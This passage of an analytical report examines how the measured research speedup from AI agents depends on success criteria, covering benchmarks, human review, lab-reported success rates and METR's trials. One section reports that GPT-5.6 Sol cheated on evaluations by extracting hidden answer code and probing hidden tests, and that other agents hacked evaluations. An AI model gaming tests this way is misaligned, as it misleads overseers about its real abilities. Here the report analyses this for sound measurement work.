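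The human comparison is also demanding, because SDPO is a successful, published idea and many research projects produce nothing comparable. The NanoGPT contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. Suppose five research teams attempted Epoch AI's task, and one found SDPO while the others found nothing. The average team would have achieved 20% of the gain, and Sol's 15% would be three-quarters of the human average. Epoch AI did not test multiple human teams, so its study compares the models with one good discovery rather than with a typical researcher.

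Achieving 15% of the gain also doesn't imply a 15% saving in time. If Sol's technique doesn't help a researcher find SDPO, the researcher still has to do all the work and also spends time checking a misleading write-up, so the speedup is below 1x.

An earlier test with an easier success criterion gave a similar result. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) withheld the new method from each of five published papers and asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the existing baselines. The agent succeeded in 1 of 15 evaluations. It used a much older model than Epoch AI's two, so its success rate is weak evidence of how current models would do.

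### Efficiency against the best expert

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported a far more favourable headline result. It was designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports back. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, who worked through the same coding agent with the same budget. The best expert attempt on each task became the human baseline.

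The headline metric, the compute multiplier, is a ratio of computing time. Evaluators take the final score of the weaker of two attempts and measure how soon the stronger one reached it. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15x to 4.37x.

Final scores show a much smaller lead than the compute multiplier does. With the starting solution at 0 and the best expert at 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. The two measures describe the same runs but differ because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose that doubling the computing time adds 0.12 to an expert's score. A lead of 0.14 is then worth 2^(0.14 ÷ 0.12), or about 2.2 times the computing time. The choice of measure affects the trend even more. The compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December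 2025, while the final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

Opus 4.8 had caught up with the best experts by average final score (1.01) but not by compute multiplier (0.84x). A pass-or-fail cut-off would give yet another result. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.92, only 0.09 less than Opus 4.8, but if each model always got its average score, a pass mark at the expert's level would give Opus 4.8 full credit and Sol none. Jaffe and Sherburn decided against using a time horizon partly because tasks with continuous scores have no natural threshold.

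The comparison sets a strict human baseline, because it uses the best expert on each task but the average of the model's six runs. If three experts needed 40, 60 and 80 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier would be 2x against the best expert and 3x against the median. An average attempt also cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, so the money for one expert attempt would buy about 32 model runs, from which a researcher could keep the best. On the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost throughout, so the two curves never crossed and the model had no well-defined expenditure horizon.

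The test also favours the models because every task has a fast, reliable scoring program, which research problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. The same proportional drop would take Opus 5.5 from 2.3x to 1.1x. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect. The experts in the baseline also had access to scoring, so withholding it from them too would make the comparison more favourable to the model.

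Neither 2.3x nor 1.14 is a research speedup, because neither includes human time. If a researcher could spend ten hours instructing the AI and checking its work on one of these problems, then accept the result, the speedup over the median expert's 67 hours would be 6.7x. If the result needed another 30 hours of the researcher's work, the speedup would be 1.7x.

TasteVal's headline result differs from Epoch AI's partly because the two tests gave credit for different things. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most adjusted or combined published techniques, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions. A well-chosen combination of known methods could outscore the best expert in TasteVal, whereas models in Epoch AI's test had to match the gain from a method they had never seen.

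## What is accepted as a success

A test program, an expert reviewer and the person who needs the result may score the same work differently, so the measured speedup also depends on which of them scores it.

### Automated tests against human review

In August 2025, METR compared tests with human review on 18 real software tasks. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000. The projects' maintainers had already done the tasks during METR's developer trial, taking 20 minutes to four hours each and 1.3 hours on average. METR started with the shortest tasks and chose those for which the maintainer had also written tests.

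An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests used to check its code. The code passed in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR staff then took one random run from each of 15 tasks and judged whether a maintainer could merge the code (add it to the project) without substantial further work. Four of the 15 runs had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

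| Fault | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every run had at least three of these faults. Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed, although four runs are too few to be sure.

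METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of these drafts ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those averages imply about 48 minutes for a draft that had failed, or about 22 minutes more than for one that had passed. The estimates are rough, and they come from people who had not written the original code.

Doing a task from scratch took 78 minutes on average. Suppose instructions and review take 15 minutes per task. A maintainer who merges the four drafts that pass the tests and redoes the other 11 gets a speedup of 1.1x, but the merged code falls short of the project's standard. A maintainer who applies the full standard and redoes all 15 gets 0.84x. Repairing every draft gives 1.4x, and the code meets the full standard.

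The two projects also have unusually high standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them. A researcher writing a script for one experiment may not need full documentation. The reviewers judged the core function correct in three of the 15 drafts, so a researcher who needed nothing else would have seen a 20% success rate. METR used a basic agent, and more specific instructions might have prevented some of the faults.

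### Whether maintainers would merge the code

For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. It also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' inconsistency.

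Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, or 35 points without the adjustment. METR also calculated time horizons under each judge:

| Model | 50% horizon, tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
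| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The choice of judge changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5 ranks second when judged by the tests but ties for last when judged by the maintainers, and METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The individual horizons are imprecise because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large gap between the two columns a solid finding. Evidence that the gap was widening over time was weak and depended on which models METR included.

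All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap for current models is unknown. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults.

### When the researcher is the judge

Research questions rarely come with tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the experiment in which researchers who had written two unpublished papers scored agents' papers on the same questions 2 and 1 out of 6. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a tabular model has drifted from the data it started with.

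The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. They did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers because the agents had relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions that the evidence did not support.

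Whether the agents succeeded depends on the standard:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Completing the engineering | Both met it |
| Producing minor findings of interest to the original authors | Both met it |
| Approval from the most lenient AI reviewer | Early drafts met it |
| Approval from the agents' own AI reviewer | Neither met it in any round of revision |
| The conference's nine-page limit | Neither met it |
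| Acceptance by the original authors | Neither met it |

Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that the authors would accept a paper and a 60% chance that they would find something of interest in it.

The original authors were well placed to judge because they had spent months on the same questions. Their position was also similar to that of a researcher who delegates a project and must decide whether the result is useful. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, along with the small sample and the core team's public scepticism about runaway AI self-improvement. When they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw many of the same failures.

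A rejection doesn't show how much time an agent saved. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews, and some of the code might have been reusable, but nobody measured how long it would have taken them to turn the agents' work into an acceptable paper. METR's staff found no use for the AI-designed evaluations that Newsroom America described, but a good idea in one could still have saved them some time.

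### How to count cheating

AI models sometimes pass tests by cheating, which METR defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within its intended limits. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

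Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such runs as failures. For this model, the choice changed the measured time horizon by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
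| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities.

Dropping cheating runs gives an unbiased success rate only if cheating is unrelated to whether the agent could have solved the task. If an agent attempts a task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheating runs, its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 40% if they are dropped and 70% if they count as successes. If the agent could have solved only one of those five runs honestly, it would have succeeded in 30% of runs without cheating, so the 40% figure is too high. Dropping the runs overstates the success rate in this way whenever an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck.

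Dropping runs also removed all of METR's data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. With so few results at that length, the point where the curve crosses 50% is very uncertain.

Counting cheating as failure is usually right when measuring a research speedup, because a researcher can't use an answer copied from the test. The rule may be too harsh when measuring what the model could do under stricter instructions, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

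Changing what is accepted as a success affects the speedup for shorter tasks much less than it affects the horizon. For four-hour tasks with 30 minutes of instructions and checking, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours imply success rates of 70%, 91% and 97%, and speedups of 2.3x, 4.6x and 6.3x. These estimates assume that every failure is noticed and that success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5. No researcher would achieve the 6.3x speedup, because it depends on counting copied answers as usable work.

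All three treatments depend on the evaluator recognising cheating, since any cheating that the evaluator misses counts as success under each of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that appeared successful until METR found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way.

### Strict judges make mistakes too

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to address this, by having three engineers check each of 1,699 older benchmark problems and keeping 500, but many faulty tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

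In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem's description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.

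The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so even an excellent programmer might score no more than 84%. Some models passed faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones.

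Human reviewers can also be too strict, so a judge who rejects more work is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 50 are valid. A set of tests accepts 48 valid results and 15 invalid ones, so the measured success rate is 63%. A strict reviewer accepts 30 valid results and 2 invalid ones, so the measured rate is 32%. The reviewer's rate is further from the true rate of 50%, and the reviewer makes 22 mistakes while the tests make 17.

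Whether the tests or the reviewer gives the larger speedup depends on how much time a missed error wastes. Suppose four-hour tasks need 30 minutes of instructions and checking with either one, and the researcher redoes any rejected work. If each missed error wastes four hours, the speedup is 1.6x with the tests and 1.2x with the reviewer. If it wastes 40 hours, the speedups are 0.5x and 1.0x. The reviewer gives the larger speedup once a missed error wastes more than about nine and a half hours.

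### Estimating the judge's error

Correcting for a judge's mistakes requires two numbers: the share of valid results that the judge accepts (u) and the share of invalid results that the judge accepts (m). If p is the true success rate, the measured acceptance rate A is

A = up + m(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (A − m) ÷ (u − m)

An evaluator can estimate u, the share of good work that is accepted, by mixing in work known to be good, as METR did with the human-written changes. Mixing in work with known faults gives an estimate of m, the share of bad work that is accepted, provided the faults are as hard to spot as the AI's own. METR's adjustment uses a u of 68% and assumes that m is zero, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate has a true success rate of 50%. If m were 10%, the true rate would be 41%.

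The estimate of u is uncertain too. With 47 human-written changes, a 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from roughly 54% to 80%, which would put that model's true success rate between 42% and 63% even if m is zero. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. METR reports that the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches.

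Evaluators need to check what a judge rejects as well as what it accepts. For 27 issues, METR showed maintainers AI changes that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found valid work on only one issue. The sample was small and not random, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, partly because it covered only problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI also checked whether tests could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether maintainers would merge the particular changes that failed.

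If nobody knows which results are valid, two judges can assess the same work independently. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, did this with two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the actual agreement of about 75% was only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this fraction Cohen's kappa.

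Good agreement between judges doesn't prove accuracy, because they can make the same mistakes. Judges can also differ systematically. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers marked 34.1% of tasks as broken, while AI agents under human supervision marked 27.4%. OpenAI found the largest difference in tests that were too lax, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the supervised agents in 4.1%.

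AI reviewers of research need the same checks. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that AI reviewers rated AI-written papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, but did not calibrate those ratings against human decisions. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer kept rejecting papers that the experts also rejected. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have done the same, so giving the AI reviewer the original authors' papers as well would help show whether it could recognise good research.

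## Success rates and time savings in working AI laboratories

In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them. These tasks are real work, so they have no answer key. OpenAI uses another AI system to judge which attempts succeeded.

### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), dated 6 September, covers tasks from January to July. An agentic classifier (an AI agent that examines records and sorts them into categories) looked for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, which it used as a proxy for difficulty. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its chart omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

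Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly change the success rate. Suppose the classifier can't determine how 30 of 100 tasks ended, and 46% of the other 70 succeeded. The agents could then have succeeded on anywhere from 32 to 62 of the 100 tasks. Tasks with clear outcomes are also likely to be easy to check, so the published rates may be a poor guide to work where a researcher would struggle to tell a good result from a bad one.

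In the September figures, a task counts as a success even if a person had to step in. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeed on 40% of such tasks under that rule, they succeed unaided on fewer than 20%. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human steering, so an agent could meet it while failing most tasks of that length.

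The second account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), describes tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI had updated its methodology since September, so the two accounts don't form a single series.

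These estimates assume that a researcher spends 30 minutes instructing the AI and checking its work, notices every failure, and redoes failed work by hand. On a three-hour task, the speedup is 1.07x at a 23% success rate and 1.4x at 46%, so doubling the success rate raises the speedup by only about a third. On a six-hour task, increasing the success rate from 13% to 35% raises the speedup from 1.05x to 1.4x.

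Those speedups are too low if researchers can rescue some of the failures. Suppose agents complete 35% of six-hour tasks unaided and another 25% after half an hour of steering. Counting only the unaided successes gives a speedup of 1.4x, while counting both gives 2.0x. A criterion that rules out interventions is a good test of autonomy, but it leaves out much of the time agents save people who work alongside them.

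### Differences between kinds of work

Success rates varied widely by type of task. All five rates in the table come from OpenAI's November account, two of them through *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The speedups assume each task takes three hours by hand and 30 minutes of attention with an agent.

| Type of task | Success rate | Speedup |
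|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.7x |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 2.2x |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.2x |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | 1.1x |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% | 1.1x |

Inference and serving systems are the software that runs a finished model. A researcher who used to divide a week equally among the five types of work would get an overall speedup of 1.5x. If agents then took over monitoring with no human attention, the speedup would rise only to 1.6x. OpenAI makes the same point more generally, saying that the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

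The mix of tasks can also change a company's average success rate. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks throughout the year. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the delegated tasks to half, the average rises from 39% to 52% even though the agents haven't improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Researchers who come to trust an agent may instead give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement.

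Some tasks may be wrongly counted as successes. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), OpenAI found that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial time to correct. If the classifier counts 46% of three-hour tasks as successes, but a tenth of those successes contain a fault that later wastes ten hours, the faults add an average of 28 minutes per task and reduce the speedup from 1.4x to 1.2x.

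The time savings also come with a large computing bill. In October, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for its NanoGPT estimates, an eight-hour day of a researcher's time costs $1,200. Together, the researcher and the agents cost as much as three researchers, so they would need a 3x speedup to produce each result at the same cost as a researcher working alone. OpenAI probably pays less than the list price to run its own models.

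### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, although the chart covers only one period. Naam compared the two companies at 80% success in November 2026. Google's agents reached that level on tasks of about nine minutes and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam estimated that benchmark results would predict 80% horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

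The 16 minutes is an adjusted figure. Some requests fail because they are ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool that the agent relies on breaks. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for such failures. If a share d of tasks fails for these reasons, the success rate on the remaining tasks is

adjusted rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − d)

With d at 10%, a measured rate of 72% becomes 80%.

Even a small allowance moves the 80% horizon a long way, as OpenAI's own figures illustrate. The geometric midpoints of its two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting a METR-style logistic curve to the two October success rates at those midpoints gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon matches Naam's figure partly by coincidence, because this calculation makes no adjustment and extends the curve far below two hours. Dividing both success rates by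 0.9 and refitting the curve raises the 80% horizon to 26 minutes.

The same method gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March. By October the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, but the 80% horizon had grown by only about a third. Naam found that the task length at which OpenAI's agents reached 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern, which in both cases depended partly on how steep the fitted curve happened to be.

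The evidence supports the claim that a benchmark horizon is not a reliable guide to the length of task a laboratory can safely delegate. It does not establish Naam's broader conclusion that benchmark charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in real research, because several differences between the benchmark and laboratory measurements could produce a large gap even if the agents were equally capable in both settings.

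Naam's benchmark time horizons are estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The conversion assumes that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index, as it did among the models METR had tested. Newer models may not follow that rule. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, about four hours, is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine minutes. Those gaps are still large, but they compare the companies' newer agents with an older model from another company.

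The human times may also reflect different levels of expertise. METR's contractors were new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates are for such experts, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could be a 160-minute task in METR's suite. That would reduce Naam's ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. OpenAI's September account refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the size of this correction is unknown.

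The remaining difference could easily come from the tasks. Benchmark tasks tend to have clear instructions and a definite end, whereas a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or on an undocumented system. Naam regards this as a bias in the benchmarks, and it is one when they are used to predict time savings in a laboratory. It doesn't imply that an agent would do worse than its benchmark score on an equally clear request.

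Ratios of task lengths also make the gap look larger than the difference in success rates does. On the October curve, the success rate falls from 80% to 64% for a task 3.3 times as long as the 80% horizon, and to 28% for one 33 times as long. A researcher would notice either drop, but a fall from 80% to 64% is much less dramatic than a threefold error in the horizon.

Tasks longer than the 16-minute level can still be worth delegating. If a three-hour task takes 30 minutes of attention and every failure is noticed, delegating it breaks even at a success rate of 17%, and OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of such tasks. A 16-minute task that needed the same 30 minutes of attention would be faster to do by hand. Delegating short tasks saves time only if instructions and checks are very quick.

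### Trials that time the work

Success rates don't measure how long people spend on the work, which METR tried to measure directly in randomised trials. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on issues in their own open-source projects. The implied standard was code they would accept into a project they knew well. That standard is demanding. In METR's later test on some of the same tasks, no agent-written draft was ready to merge.

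METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR published the results in February 2026:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
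| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The first result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools of early 2025 could do far less on their own than newer agents. The second trial covers newer agents, but METR considers it unreliable evidence of their effect. Both of its confidence intervals include zero effect, and the selection of developers and tasks probably biased its speedup estimates downwards.

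Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate probably also discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

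Leaving out a single task on which AI saves a lot of time can change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that each take four hours by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, which gives a speedup of 1.1x. Adding a tenth task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI raises the speedup to 56 ÷ 34.4, or 1.6x. The tenth task belongs in the calculation only if the developer would have done it without AI.

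Unfinished tasks caused a similar bias. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If people abandon the hardest tasks when working without AI, the tasks they finish make that way of working look faster than it is.

The success criterion also varied between the two groups, so their times were not always for the same accepted result. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. If AI halves the time for a task but the developer uses an hour of the saving to write better tests, the measured speedup is smaller even though the result is better. Accepting weaker code instead makes the measured speedup larger.

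METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It has considered assigning people fixed tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit, and running shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay. Another option is to have each participant work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce selective submission of tasks, but would give people who dislike working without AI even more reason not to take part.

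### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains than any trial has found, estimating 12x productivity for people using the most capable internal model. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The 12x estimate came from informal Slack polls and from interviews. For its assessment of the company, METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

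The 12x figure has no stated success criterion. Each person decides what "productive" means, which tasks to include and whether to subtract time spent on failures. A researcher who remembers one analysis that took an hour instead of two days could honestly answer 16x, even if the rest of the week went no faster.

METR examined seven people in its survey of technical workers who had given at least two estimates of 10x or more for the value of their work. It could inspect public results from two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two others. One person's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought speed or quantity described the gain better than value. These cases are a reason not to take answers like 12x literally, though seven are too few to establish a general correction factor.

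The wording of a question can make a large difference. Asking staff what they would give up to keep AI tools seems to produce a lower estimate than asking directly about productivity. OpenAI asked research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the full team without them, and agents multiply everyone's output equally, the multiplier is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7x. This is also a self-report, about a hypothetical choice at a different company, and respondents may have expected to keep older tools.

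METR's other main figure for Anthropic, the 1.9x acceleration in benchmark progress, is based on the company's internal capability index and not on anyone's working time. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5x to 2.8x. After allowing for uncertainty beyond statistical error, METR estimated the overall acceleration at about 2x, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. The benchmarks in the index have success criteria, namely their pass marks and scoring rules, but these apply to the finished models and not to the research that produced them.

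The two figures can be compared using the formula from Kwa, in which a laboratory's pace grows with its researchers' output to the power of 0.55. A 12-fold rise in output would then speed up the laboratory 3.9-fold, while a 1.9-fold pace implies a 3.2-fold rise in output. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. AI alone would then produce a 1.7-fold pace, which implies a 2.7-fold rise in output. This is close to the 2.8-fold rise that Kwa derived from Anthropic's merged code before adjusting for wordier AI-written programs.

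Differences in timing and baseline explain some of the remaining gap. The 12x figure is for one month, compared with having no AI. The 1.9x figure is an average over a year, compared with a period when Anthropic's staff already used AI. If those earlier tools had already made the laboratory 1.2 times as fast, its pace would now be about 2.3 times what it would be without AI. That corresponds to a 4.5-fold rise in researchers' output, which is still well short of 12-fold.

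Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the benchmark acceleration may hold only for well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration would be 1.6x.

The estimate also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's published documents had first put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, then at about 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

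OpenAI's index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's index since late 2024. OpenAI's index rose only 1.2 times as fast, while its agents' success rates on longer tasks at least doubled. The two indices use different sets of benchmarks, so the ratio is rough at best, but it suggests that a large rise in agents' success rates need not produce an equally large rise in the pace of progress.

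The causes are also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Both could be right if the company increased inputs other than training compute, such as staff or computing power for experiments. The share due to AI would then be smaller than METR's 80%.

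Outsiders can't settle this from the published assessment. Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely but acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration at the time.

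## Why strict criteria can shrink measured gains in safety research

METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic from how capable the company's models are. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. There is reason to expect a lower figure even if safety researchers use the same AI, because some of their results have to meet a stricter success criterion.

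Research to make AI systems more capable often aims to show that a model can do something, while much safety research aims to show that a model almost never does something. An experiment can find no harmful behaviour because the model is safe, or just as easily because the experiment was badly built. If nobody notices the fault, people may rely on the result when they decide whether to release the model or let it work unsupervised.

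In the break-even formula for missed errors, this means more failures get past the check (a higher m) and each one wastes more time (a higher L). Researchers can lower m by checking more slowly, but that raises c, the time they spend on instructions and checks. An increase in m, L or c raises the success rate an AI needs before delegating to it saves time.

### Errors that look like good results

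Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing nothing harmful. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of how a model will behave in use have the same limit, becoming less precise as a behaviour gets rarer.

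*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that can use 500 samples to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then samples from that version. To correct for the change, it weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

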